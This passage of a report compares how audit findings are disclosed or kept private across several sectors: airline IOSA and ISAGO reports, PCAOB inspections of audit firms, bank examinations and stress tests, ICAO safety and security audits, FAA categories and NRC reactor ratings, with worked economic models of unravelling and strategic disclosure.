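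Even if Corvane consents, IATA will not give access to a report to an interested party that could be legally required to make it public, for example under a public-records law. Regulators apply for access under a separate rule, which requires them to give a reason and get the airline's authorisation.

In the older request system, since replaced by IATA Connect, the requester selected a purpose and a level of disclosure, the report's owner approved or rejected the request, and the requester could follow its status, according to IATA's *IOSA Repository User Guide*. The system's records of these steps show who received permission and why, but not who opened the report or how often. Neither the guide nor the manual's rules on reports and sharing mention an access log, which some chemical and cloud security regimes use. IATA Connect may well keep one, but the manual does not require IATA to show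 it to the airline. If a passage from Corvane's report leaked, Corvane would know which organisations had permission to read the report but might not know which of their employees had read it.

IATA can also study all the reports together and may publish statistics that do not identify any airline. This lets airlines learn which faults are common without learning which airlines had them.

IATA takes a different view of accident investigations, which governments carry out. IATA (2026) complained that only 63% of investigations into accidents between 2019 and 2023 had produced the completed report that international rules require, and that leaving reports unpublished withholds lessons that could improve safety. The same argument applies to audits, which can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But fear of publicity might keep non-members out of IOSA, which is voluntary for them, whereas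 an airline cannot opt out of an accident investigation.

### Why airlines agree to share

If ten airlines all codeshared with one another and each inspected the other nine, they would need 90 audits. If each airline is audited once and shares the report, they need only ten. IATA says that sharing has saved the industry more than 6,400 redundant audits, by its own count. That figure is hard to check because those audits never happened, but both airlines plainly benefit from sharing. The airline that reads the report saves the cost of an audit, and the audited airline hosts fewer inspectors.

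Under IATA's rules, Meridel is as responsible for its decision when it uses a shared report as it would be if it had audited Corvane itself. It must also keep monitoring Corvane's operations and ask Corvane directly about anything the report leaves unclear. Meridel therefore has good reason to read the evidence and not rely on the registry entry alone.

Regulators use IOSA too. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses it when it approves foreign codeshare partners of American airlines, and China's aviation regulator has included it in its guidance on codeshare audits. The European Union's regulator uses it when it authorises airlines from outside the EU. (The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits the work of regulators themselves under separate disclosure rules.)

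Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority signed an agreement with IATA for access to the reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, the authority planned to use them to oversee foreign airlines and assess new ones that wanted to fly to Australia. It also expected to receive information on Australian carriers. The terms of the agreement were not released, so outsiders cannot tell how an airline's consent works under it.

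An airline is less free to withhold its audit report when whoever asks for it controls something the airline needs. Corvane can refuse a curious competitor without consequence, but it may lose a route if it refuses a regulator that is deciding whether to let it land.

### Ground handlers share with a club of customers

IATA runs a similar programme for ground handlers, the companies that load baggage and cargo and guide aircraft around the airport. The IATA Safety Audit for Ground Operations (ISAGO) began in response to concern about accidents and their cost. According to IATA's *ISAGO Program Manual* (2024), ground handlers did not face regulations like those for airlines and airports, so the audit requires them to have a safety management system.

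The public registry works much as it does in IOSA. A handler must close all its audit findings. Its registration lasts 24 months, and anyone can look it up. IATA lists more than 230 registered handlers and more than 430 accredited stations, which are a handler's operations at particular airports.

Only airlines that have joined ISAGO can read the full reports. They subscribe for access to more than 500 reports, while the handlers pay for the audits. ISAGO had 169 member airlines in November 2024. An airline that needs a handler at an unfamiliar airport can compare reports before it approaches anyone. Meridel can't compare codeshare partners that way, because it has to ask each airline for permission first.

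The difference probably reflects who reads the reports. A ground handler's reports go to its customers, who can insist on seeing them before they sign a contract, whereas an airline's reports go to other airlines, which may be its partners on some routes and its competitors on others.

ISAGO and IOSA have also differed in when reports are released. In May 2009, when airlines still shared ISAGO audits through a pool, IATA (2009) proposed in slides that pool members get a preliminary report within 30 days of the closing meeting and a final report once the audit had closed. The preliminary report would tell an airline about a fault while the fault could still affect its aircraft. Under IOSA, the audited airline receives the final report only after it has closed its findings, so a partner reading a new report generally learns about problems after they have been fixed. This makes it easier for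 the audited airline to consent to release, but makes the report less useful as a warning.

The 2009 proposal also allowed regulators and airport authorities to read the reports. Handlers' representatives objected to giving regulators access without telling the audited company. A handler might accept a regulator reading its report but still want to know when, so that it could explain a finding or prepare for questions.

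Subscribers use the reports. In data from 21 airline groups for 2024, IATA counted 446 audits that airlines had cancelled because of ISAGO and 271 stations for which the groups had used reports in choosing suppliers. Both figures show that sharing reduces duplicate work, but neither measures whether fewer accidents happen on the ground.

### Accident rates and what they can show

IATA says IOSA improves safety. In 2025 airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) attributes 30 of the year's 51 accidents to registered airlines, which made about 3.7 times as many flights as the others.

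The two groups differ in more than their audits. Registered airlines fly mostly jets, while other airlines rely much more on turboprops, which are smaller propeller aircraft often used on short routes. In 2025, jets had 1.03 accidents per million flights and turboprops had 4.08.

On a rough calculation, aircraft type alone could produce nearly the whole gap in accident rates between registered and unregistered airlines, even if the audit had no effect. Dividing the number of accidents by the accident rate gives about 3.7 million turboprop flights in 2025 and about 8.2 million flights by unregistered airlines. If unregistered airlines made all the turboprop flights, and risk depended only on the type of aircraft, their turboprops would have had 15 accidents and their remaining 4.6 million flights, by jet, about 4.7. That is 19.7 accidents in 8.2 million flights, or about 2.4 per million, compared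 with 1.03 per million for registered airlines, which would have flown only jets.

Aircraft type cannot explain all of the real gap, because registered airlines fly turboprops too. IATA's members, nearly all of which are registered, had 1.08 turboprop accidents per million flights, compared with an overall rate of 4.08. But the turboprop rate also varied by region, from zero in North America to 14.96 in Africa. Regulators, runways, weather and airlines' training budgets all differ between regions.

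The registry also selects for safety directly. An airline has to close its audit findings to join, and IATA can suspend an airline whose regulator suspends its operating certificate. Weak airlines are therefore more likely to be outside the registry, or to leave it, even if the audit makes no airline safer. A better test of the audit's effect would follow airlines before and after they joined and compare them with similar airlines that joined later.

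Fatal accidents are too rare for comparisons of single years to be reliable. According to IATA's fact sheet, registered airlines had no fatal accidents in 2023. In 2024, unregistered airlines had the better record. IATA's measure of fatality risk, which counts a crash with no survivors as one and any other fatal accident as a fraction, was 0.00 per million flights for unregistered airlines and 0.06 for all airlines. In 2025, the figure for unregistered airlines rose to 0.45.

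None of these figures can show whether confidentiality helps. Every registered airline has the same kind of public entry and the same control over who sees its report, so there is no group with published reports to compare. Even a perfect estimate of the audit's effect would not show whether publishing every report would make airlines safer or less candid with auditors.

### When a refusal is bad news

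If Corvane refuses the request, Meridel has to decide how to interpret the refusal. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument that some economists would apply to restaurants that show no grade. It is called unravelling because staying silent becomes a worse choice for one seller after another.

Suppose Meridel is considering codeshares with five airlines. If it could read their reports, it would value a codeshare with A at $10 million, B at $8 million, C at $6 million, D at $4 million and E at $2 million. Each airline knows its own value. Without the reports, Meridel knows the five values but not which airline has which, so it offers each airline that withholds its report the average value of all the airlines that withhold theirs.

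| Airlines still silent | Offer to each silent airline | Airlines that gain by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $6 million | A and B |
| C, D, E | $4 million | C |
| D, E | $3 million | D |
| E | $2 million | None |

A and B are worth more than the average, so they share their reports first. The average for the remaining airlines is then lower, which gives C a reason to share, and then D. Only E gains nothing by sharing, and Meridel can work out E's value from the fact that it didn't share. Meridel can therefore learn the value of every airline, although no rule forced any of them to disclose.

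IOSA meets two conditions that this argument depends on. Meridel can see from the public registry that a report exists, so Corvane cannot pretend to have none. IATA supplies the report from its own files, so Corvane cannot remove an unfavorable page. An airline outside the registry is harder to judge, because it may have no report.

But unravelling also requires sharing to be cheap. Suppose sharing costs an airline $2.5 million, mainly because a competitor might learn something useful. A still shares, since it keeps $7.5 million rather than the $6 million it would get by staying silent. The offer to the other four then falls to $5 million, and B shares to keep $5.5 million. Now the offer to C, D and E is $4 million. C would keep only $3.5 million if it shared, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Meridel would therefore be wrong to treat C as if it were E. IATA's non-disclosure agreement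 lowers the cost of sharing, and so does the rule that lets an airline show its report informally without giving anyone a copy.

An airline may also refuse to share its report for reasons unrelated to the contents. Suppose there are two airlines of each kind, and one of each pair refuses every request on its lawyers' advice. Those five airlines are worth $30 million in total. If the other D and E also refuse, to hide poor reports, the seven that refuse are worth $36 million in total, or an average of about $5.1 million each. The other D and E gain by refusing, because this average is higher than the value their reports would justify. The other C still shares its report, because the report is worth $6 million. A refusal is still somewhat bad news, but customers can no longer infer from it that an airline is the worst.

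Meridel should therefore treat a refusal as a strong warning only if Corvane normally shares its report with partners, has no commercial reason to fear Meridel and wants the deal. Meridel can also require the report for every codeshare, so that a refusal ends the negotiation and Meridel does not have to guess what it means. A competitor with no deal to offer should infer very little from a refusal. If IATA turns down the request because of the requester's own legal obligations, the requester learns nothing about the airline's safety.

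For passengers, the unravelling never begins. They do not see the requests for reports or the refusals, and the safest airline cannot set itself apart by publishing its own report. IATA also discourages airlines from advertising an audit with no findings as a success. This is reasonable, since a lenient auditor could produce the same result. But because every registered airline is silent about its findings, passengers have no reason to think worse of any one of them.

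## Audit firms and banks: findings kept private while they are fixed

An airline can keep its audit report from most readers indefinitely, but US law makes some of an audit firm's faults public immediately and keeps others private only if the firm corrects them within 12 months. US bank regulators keep most of their examiners' findings secret indefinitely, but they publish stress test results for the largest banks.

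### How the accounting regulator splits its reports

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002, after accounting scandals brought down Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it.

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. They choose which audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the staff. If they still suspect a fault after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing, and the firm can reply.

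The report has two parts. Part I is public, and its most important section, Part I.A, covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, for example because an auditor never tested whether a client's reported sales took place. Part II covers the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should make all its audits sound. A typical problem here would be that the firm's partners rarely review their teams' work, so nobody notices missing tests.

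Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that created the PCAOB, governs Part II. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation Spotlight*, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay out of the public report if the firm addresses them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them in an expanded version of the report.

The PCAOB also hides the names of the companies whose audits were deficient, calling them Issuer A, Issuer B and so on. The law doesn't require this. A board member describes it in the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* as a decision from the organisation's early days. A shareholder can therefore read that an audit firm fell short in 8 of 64 audits without knowing whether their company's audit was one of them.

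### From inspection to release

In 2026, PCAOB staff drew up an example timeline for a firm that has an inspection every year:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | The firm's clients close the accounts that it will audit. |
| April to August 2025 | PCAOB inspectors examine some of those audits. |
| 31 March 2026 | The PCAOB dates its report, and the 12 months begin. |
| 30 June 2026 | Target date for publishing Part I. |
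| 31 March 2027 | The firm must have dealt with the criticisms in Part II. |
| 31 July 2027 | The PCAOB aims to decide, at the earliest, whether the firm has done enough. |

The Act sets a deadline for the firm but not for the PCAOB, which has taken between four months and three years after the firm's deadline to reach its decisions. At the slowest pace, the decision in this example would come in March 2030, more than five years after the clients closed their accounts. A firm that loses can also ask the SEC to review the decision before anything is published.

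Public release has also been slow in practice. The PCAOB first released a Part II on a Big Four accounting firm, Deloitte, in October 2011. The criticisms came from a 2007 inspection, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011). After a 2018 inspection of Deloitte, the PCAOB published Part I in April 2020 but did not release the private criticisms in Part II until 24 January 2023, as Bloomberg Tax's *Deloitte Cited For Not Disclosing Auditor Financial Ties* (2023) reported. Some partners and staff had not disclosed their financial holdings, which the firm needs to know to ensure that its auditors have no stake in a client.

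The criticism from the 2021 inspection came out on 3 February 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for quality control issues* (2025). By then, inspectors had found the same problem three more times. Deloitte's own checks for the year to December 2020 had found that 20% of the partners and principals it sampled had unreported financial relationships, as did 33% of the managing directors and managers. Deloitte said it had begun a multi-year effort to improve its controls. The PCAOB released criticisms of nine less prominent firms at the same time, between 15 and 23 months after the end of the 12 months they had to fix the problems.

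### What counts as a fix

PCAOB staff assess the evidence a firm submits and make a recommendation to the board, which decides. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper, reviews the results for 34 firms. Successful firms usually worked out why the fault happened and combined several remedies, such as a new mandatory checklist, training for everyone concerned and checks before partners signed. Unsuccessful firms often repeated a training course that had already failed or offered assurances without evidence. One of them ran a course for the seven partners who review other partners' audits, but only two attended.

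The staff paper gives less weight to whether the audits improved than to the firm's remedies. Strong remedies can outweigh poor results in the next inspection, while good results can't make up for weak remedies. This is fair to a firm whose reforms need time to work. But a Part II that stays private shows only that the firm made an acceptable effort, and its audits may be no better.

Publication has a similarly narrow meaning. In PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*|

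 from 2011, the board explains that releasing a criticism is a judgement on the firm's effort and progress during those 12 months. It is not a verdict on the firm's audits as a whole.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 12-month rule survived upheaval at the PCAOB. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the organisation, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

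In August 2026 the PCAOB published Part I for the six largest firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
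| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the Big Four together, the rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. The odds of so large a fall happening by chance are 1 in 14,000, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Another possible explanation, which the blog presents as speculation, is that the board or the SEC removed findings. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The improvement began before the board changed, which is some evidence in the firms' favour.

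Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential. In October 2026, PCAOB staff reported better results across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Because that report came from the inspectors' own organisation, it can't show whether the inspectors had become more lenient.

In a set of slides, PCAOB staff have also suggested rating each finding by severity and leaving the least serious ones out of reports. Their suggestions would keep the 12-month rule, and the board has not adopted them. A new quality control standard, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The PCAOB is still releasing previously private criticisms, and announced two expanded reports on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026).

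### What happens when the private part comes out

*Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich, 2018) compared changes in market share between audit firms with and without a Part II release, and found no evidence that clients reacted. If Part II told clients something new, some of them should leave when the PCAOB releases it. Firms criticized for their audit work had already lost market share after Part I came out, while those criticized for their management lost it after the 12 months ended but before the release.

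Clients apparently already knew the private findings about their audit firms. The law lets a firm show these findings to a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, and a large client can insist on seeing them. Ordinary shareholders can't insist, so the secrecy mainly affects them.

Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018), in *No news is bad news*, studied what happened to firms with yearly inspections from 2007 to 2015 once the 12 months had passed and the PCAOB could first have published. Audit fees eventually fell, which they interpreted as a loss of reputation, while clients' accounts became more reliable, as measured by unusual accounting adjustments and later corrections. Because the releases came one to four years late, this suggests that the threat of publication can prompt a firm to improve, although other reforms in those years may have contributed.

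A release can still harm an audit firm. On 25 January 2019, the PCAOB released criticisms of KPMG from two of its reports. Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues found that clients were then more likely to leave KPMG, and that audit costs were higher for those that stayed. They found no significant difference in audit quality between KPMG and its main rivals during the years the criticisms covered. But KPMG was also in the middle of a scandal over leaked PCAOB inspection plans, which gave clients another reason to leave.

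Small firms sometimes leave the market. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) used 158 released reports from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of published criticisms affected whether firms inspected every three years gave up their registration. Investors may gain if the weakest firms leave, but companies then have fewer auditors to choose from.

Critics can fairly object that the private period shields weak firms. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* used PCAOB records of quality control faults and found that firms with more faults tended to do worse audits, so investors could have used the information. Another problem in the Deloitte case was that each inspection that found the same fault started a new 12-month window.

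The best argument for keeping findings private at first is that a firm has more reason to fix a fault if doing so keeps it out of the news. None of these studies can test whether this works better than immediate publication, because every firm had the same promise of secrecy.

### Why bank ratings stay secret

American bank examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and give it an overall score. The bank's directors and senior managers see the ratings, but the bank may not publish them, even if they are excellent. Regulators do publish formal enforcement orders. Some examiners work full-time on a single large bank, and Anthropic, an AI company, has likened its outside evaluators to them.

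The usual argument for secrecy is that disclosure could cause a bank run. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1 million in a bank. Its loans will bring in $110 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only $80 million if it has to sell them today. If everyone asks for their money at once, the first 80 get it and the other 20 get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore hurry to withdraw too, even though the bank could have paid everyone if they had waited. A published rating of 4 could start such a rush. Deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, but in the United States it normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

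Disclosure can also do damage without causing a bank run. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a regulator that knows more about banks than investors do. In a simplified version, four banks each need to raise $100 million by selling their loans, and investors pay what they expect the loans to be worth. In good times the four banks' loans are worth $130 million, $110 million, $90 million and $80 million, and in bad times $120 million, $100 million, $80 million and $60 million.

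| What the regulator publishes | Banks that survive in good times | Banks that survive in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| The value of each bank's loans | 2 | 2 |
| Only whether each bank passes | 4 | 3 |

If the regulator publishes nothing in good times, investors offer each bank the average value, $102.5 million, and all four survive. Publishing each bank's value would make the two weaker banks collapse. In bad times the average is only $90 million, so all four collapse if the regulator publishes nothing. The regulator's best option is then to pass the three stronger banks together, because their loans are worth $100 million on average, and to fail the fourth.

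The result depends on strong banks being unable to prove their strength. If they could publish their ratings, investors would start to read silence as a sign of weakness, the same unravelling that puts pressure on airlines. Regulators therefore have a reason to bar even the best banks from publishing theirs. The model also treats the quality of each bank's loans as fixed. In practice, a bank has less reason to lend carefully if investors can't tell it from stronger rivals when they lend to it.

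### What published stress tests did

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its first results for individual banks in May 2009, during the financial crisis. Ten of the 19 banks tested needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, also studied later rounds and found that share prices moved more than usual, in both directions, when results came out, and that trading rose. The effects seemed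 larger for riskier banks and those with more debt.

Publishing the stress test results did not set off the bank runs that people had feared. However, the US government had promised in 2009 to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from investors, so a bank with a bad result could still get the money it needed. The tests also have to be believable. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

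### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Two days earlier it had announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

The Federal Reserve published its review of the failure on 28 April, along with examination documents that it normally keeps secret. The documents showed that examiners had criticised the bank's planning for sudden withdrawals in November 2021 and lowered its overall rating in the summer of 2022. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had begun preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not delivered it. The review concluded that examiners had not made the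 bank fix its problems quickly enough.

The published stress tests gave no warning because the bank had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024. Even a test using the 2022 scenario might not have revealed the danger, since that scenario assumed falling interest rates and the bank lost money because rates rose.

Publishing the findings might not have saved the bank. Its accounts already showed that its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its entire capital, yet most depositors stayed until March. Publication in late 2022 might only have started the run sooner. In November 2021, before rates rose, the bank could have sold bonds to repay nervous customers at much less cost, but secrecy let the problem grow until disclosure risked causing a run.

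### What a remediation window needs

When findings stay private while faults are fixed, the regulator needs a deadline as well as the audited party. Suppose inspectors privately criticise ten audit firms on the same day, and eight fix their faults within a year. If the regulator then promptly names the other two, clients of the eight can infer from the lack of an announcement that their firm has no unresolved findings. If the regulator takes another three years to decide, clients of all ten can't tell the firms apart during that time, and each has a one-in-five chance of relying on a firm that didn't fix its faults.

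Someone independent of the audited party also has to judge the fix, ideally by testing whether it worked. Whoever judges it may come under pressure too, as the dispute over the Big Four's results shows. If Congress changed the law to allow it, the PCAOB could ease suspicion of such pressure by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after firms objected.

Finally, findings should be released automatically when the audited party misses the deadline. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could leave findings open without anyone outside knowing. An automatic rule would have forced a decision. For a bank, the regulator would have to arrange new capital or emergency lending before the release date, as the US government did in 2009. If a fault returns after its private period has ended, it should not be kept private for another full year.

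## Aviation authorities and nuclear plants: safety findings published, security findings withheld

Bank examiners keep their findings secret because depositors might panic. In aviation and nuclear power, the worry is that someone might use a finding to plan an attack. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) each check both safety and security, but they publish a good deal about safety and very little about security.

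ICAO's auditors visit the government authorities that license pilots, certify airlines and supervise airports. They do not examine the airlines themselves. The safety audit, which began in 1999, tests whether a state can oversee its aviation industry well enough to prevent accidents. The security audit, which began in 2002, tests whether a state protects flights from deliberate attacks, for example by screening passengers and controlling who can reach parked aircraft.

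### How the safety results became public

Safety auditors work from a list of 790 questions, such as whether the authority trains its inspectors. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The world average was 67.71% at the end of 2024. Every question counts equally, so two states with the same score can have faults of very different seriousness.

ICAO started in 1996 with a voluntary programme that gave the full report only to the assessed state and a summary to other governments, according to its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011). ICAO's slides *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023) show that from 1999 governments received summaries of every audit, and from 2005 they received one another's full results. At first, the public got only worldwide and regional figures that named no states.

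In November 2004 an ICAO commission rejected a proposal to name 36 states that had made little progress on their faults. But in March 2006, despite strong fears that people would misread the results, the heads of national aviation authorities made it compulsory to publish a summary from March 2008 (Rosenkrans, 2007, *Leading a Quest for Transparency*).

The summaries that some states released early suggest that publication can help get faults corrected. Several authorities had left faults uncorrected because a ministry or parliament had not approved the necessary law, staff or money. A confidential report sent only to the authority puts little pressure on parliament to act.

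The 2006 agreement was a compromise that let each state choose between publishing its full report and publishing a one-page chart. The chart rated eight parts of the state's oversight system from 1 to 10 alongside the world average. The full reports averaged 152 pages and also covered the specific faults found, any shortages of money and staff, and whether the state accepted the auditors' findings.

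Of the 75 states whose choices AeroSafety World (2008) reports, 14 had published the full report by mid-2008, and 61 had published or agreed to publish only the chart. In the earlier, voluntary round, 75 of the 162 states that published anything had agreed to release a full summary report. Australia, France and the United Kingdom were among those that switched to the chart. Compulsory disclosure led every state to agree to publish something, but many published less than they had in the voluntary round.

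Anyone can now use ICAO's *USOAP Results* page to look up a state's scores in eight areas, such as airworthiness and accident investigation, and compare them with the world average. The detailed findings behind a serious warning go only to governments.

### How a safety concern gets posted

ICAO's most serious warning is a "significant safety concern". It means a state lets an airline, airport or other permit holder keep operating below minimum standards, which creates an immediate risk to international flights.

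When an ICAO audit team finds a safety concern, it tells the state immediately, and an ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss the concern. The state then has 15 days to respond with evidence. If its remedy falls short, ICAO posts the concern on a restricted website for member governments, about a month after the discovery. If the concern is still unresolved 90 days later, ICAO posts it on the public website too.

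ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, for the first time in ten years, and in March gave it 90 days to correct its faults, which mainly concerned how it certified airlines. Associated Press' *UN aviation body says Thailand lax on overseeing airlines* (2015) reports that Japan, South Korea and China temporarily stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. They did so months before the public warning, so disclosure through the restricted channel had serious consequences by itself.

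Thailand's deputy transport minister flew to Montreal to ask for more time. The transport minister later said he had been told that ICAO had agreed not to publish, according to Khaosod English's *Transport Minister 'Confused' by Safety Downgrade for Thai Airlines* (2015). ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on 18 June anyway. It removed the flag on 6 October 2017, after its auditors visited to check the fixes, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand recounts. A fixed deadline is useful here because ICAO answers to the governments it audits, and each has a reason to ask for an exception.

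ICAO stresses that a red flag concerns the government's supervision and does not necessarily mean that an airline or airport is unsafe. It refers travellers to the advice of national authorities.

ICAO (2025) credits the transparency of its safety audits with helping to make aviation the safest mode of transport. Its evidence is a graph showing that fatal accidents fell after 1999 even as traffic grew. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed in those years, and ICAO says that several efforts contributed. States' published audit scores, a more direct measure, rose by an average of 7.7 points between 2014 and 2024. But a state with a published score can still slip back, as 17 of the 42 audited from 2022 to 2024 did. They lost an average of 16.98 points while the other 25 gained an average of 11.16, so the overall average barely changed. These figures somewhat understate progress,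 because they leave out the separate visits in which ICAO often checks whether states have fixed problems.

### Two categories and no explanation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign aviation authorities but publishes only a category for each. Category 1 means the authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under a codeshare.

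Kazakhstan, which had an ICAO red flag in 2015, is trying to reach Category 1. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA completed a five-day audit there in autumn 2026, a step towards US flights by Air Astana. If Kazakhstan passes, the public will learn that it meets the standards but not what the auditors found.

The FAA can publish so little because hardly anyone has to interpret the rating. American airlines cannot sell seats on flights by a Category 2 carrier, whereas a diner has to decide what a restaurant's B grade means. The drawback is that a state that narrowly misses the standard gets the same rating as one with almost no inspectors, and outsiders have no evidence to challenge the result.

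Publishing a safety rating of another government can also cause friction. After the FAA downgraded India's rating in 2014, Indian authorities imposed extra checks on US-registered aircraft, according to NBAA (2015), an American trade group for business aviation. The FAA restored the rating in April 2015.

### Security results stay between governments

ICAO guards its security audits much more closely than its safety audits. It gives the report only to the audited state and protects all related documents with "rigorous physical controls". Other governments can see two charts on a secure website, one rating the audited state's security oversight system and the other its compliance with international security standards.

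The security audit also has a serious warning, called a significant security concern. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes a procedure with much the same early deadlines as the one for safety. ICAO sends the state the detailed finding within 15 days of the closing meeting, and the state then has at most 15 more days to act. If the problem remains, ICAO tells all member governments that an unresolved concern exists, without giving the details.

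Governments therefore learn much less about a security concern than about a safety concern, for which they receive the full technical findings. If Norway learns that a country has an unresolved security concern, it does not know whether the problem is in baggage screening or at airport gates. Norway would have to ask that country or add its own checks on arriving flights.

At the end of 2024, nine safety concerns were unresolved, and ICAO named the six states responsible: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Another 24 security concerns were unresolved in 11 states, which ICAO did not name. ICAO says that publishing security gaps could help "bad actors" with their planning.

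States with good security results sometimes announce them. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority did so in *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025), and The Nation Thailand published *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025) the day after the auditors finished their work. Outsiders cannot check these announcements against the audit reports. They also cannot infer much from another state's silence, because security is a legitimate reason to say nothing, whatever the result.

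### Reactor findings in four colours

The NRC inspects American nuclear power plants and rates most of its findings green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. If a fault could contribute to reactor core damage, its colour depends on how much it raises the yearly chance of that damage.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
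| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a reactor normally has a 20-in-a-million chance of core damage each year, and a faulty backup pump raises it to 24 in a million. The increase is four in a million, so the NRC rates the finding white. Anyone can read the inspection report online, and the NRC's *Inspection Findings* page shows the colour of each plant's most significant findings over the past four quarters.

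A white finding is serious enough to bring extra inspections. An article in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) argues against proposals to reserve closer oversight for the more serious yellow and red findings, because minor problems can come before major ones, as they did at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. Publishing the minor findings lets outsiders watch for the same pattern.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), an American advocacy group, people were already debating whether publishing security findings would reveal too much to saboteurs while the NRC was designing this system around 1999. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the danger look much greater. In November 2004 the NRC's commissioners decided to withhold specific information about security findings.

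The NRC later made part of this material public again. According to its *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors* page, the public can read the cover letter of a security inspection report but not the details. The public can also learn whether a plant's finding was green or "greater than green". The second label covers white, yellow and red, so people who live near a plant with this label cannot tell whether the fault was fairly minor or among the worst the NRC records. When the Union of Concerned Scientists ranked plants by their findings in 2025, it warned that its count might be too low for these plants.

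Each year the NRC also publishes national totals. In 2023 it carried out 184 security inspections and recorded 168 findings, of which 161 were green and two were greater than green. The other five were low-level violations, which it classifies separately. There were more findings than before the pandemic, partly because the NRC added cybersecurity inspections to the programme in 2022. The totals alone don't show this, so a reader could easily conclude that the guards had become careless.

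This is what each audit now shows the public:

| Audit | What anyone can see | What is withheld, and who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO safety | Each state's scores by area, and any serious concern still open after 90 days | Detailed findings: member governments |
| ICAO security | Worldwide figures, with no states named | Two charts per state and the existence of unresolved concerns: member governments. Full report: the audited state |
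| FAA rating | Category 1 or 2 | Findings: the FAA and the foreign authority |
| NRC safety | Inspection reports and the colour of each finding | Sensitive passages: the NRC and the plant |
| NRC security | Cover letters, "green" or "greater than green", and national totals | Exact colour and details: the NRC and the plant. Nonpublic results: committees of Congress |

### Accidents and attackers

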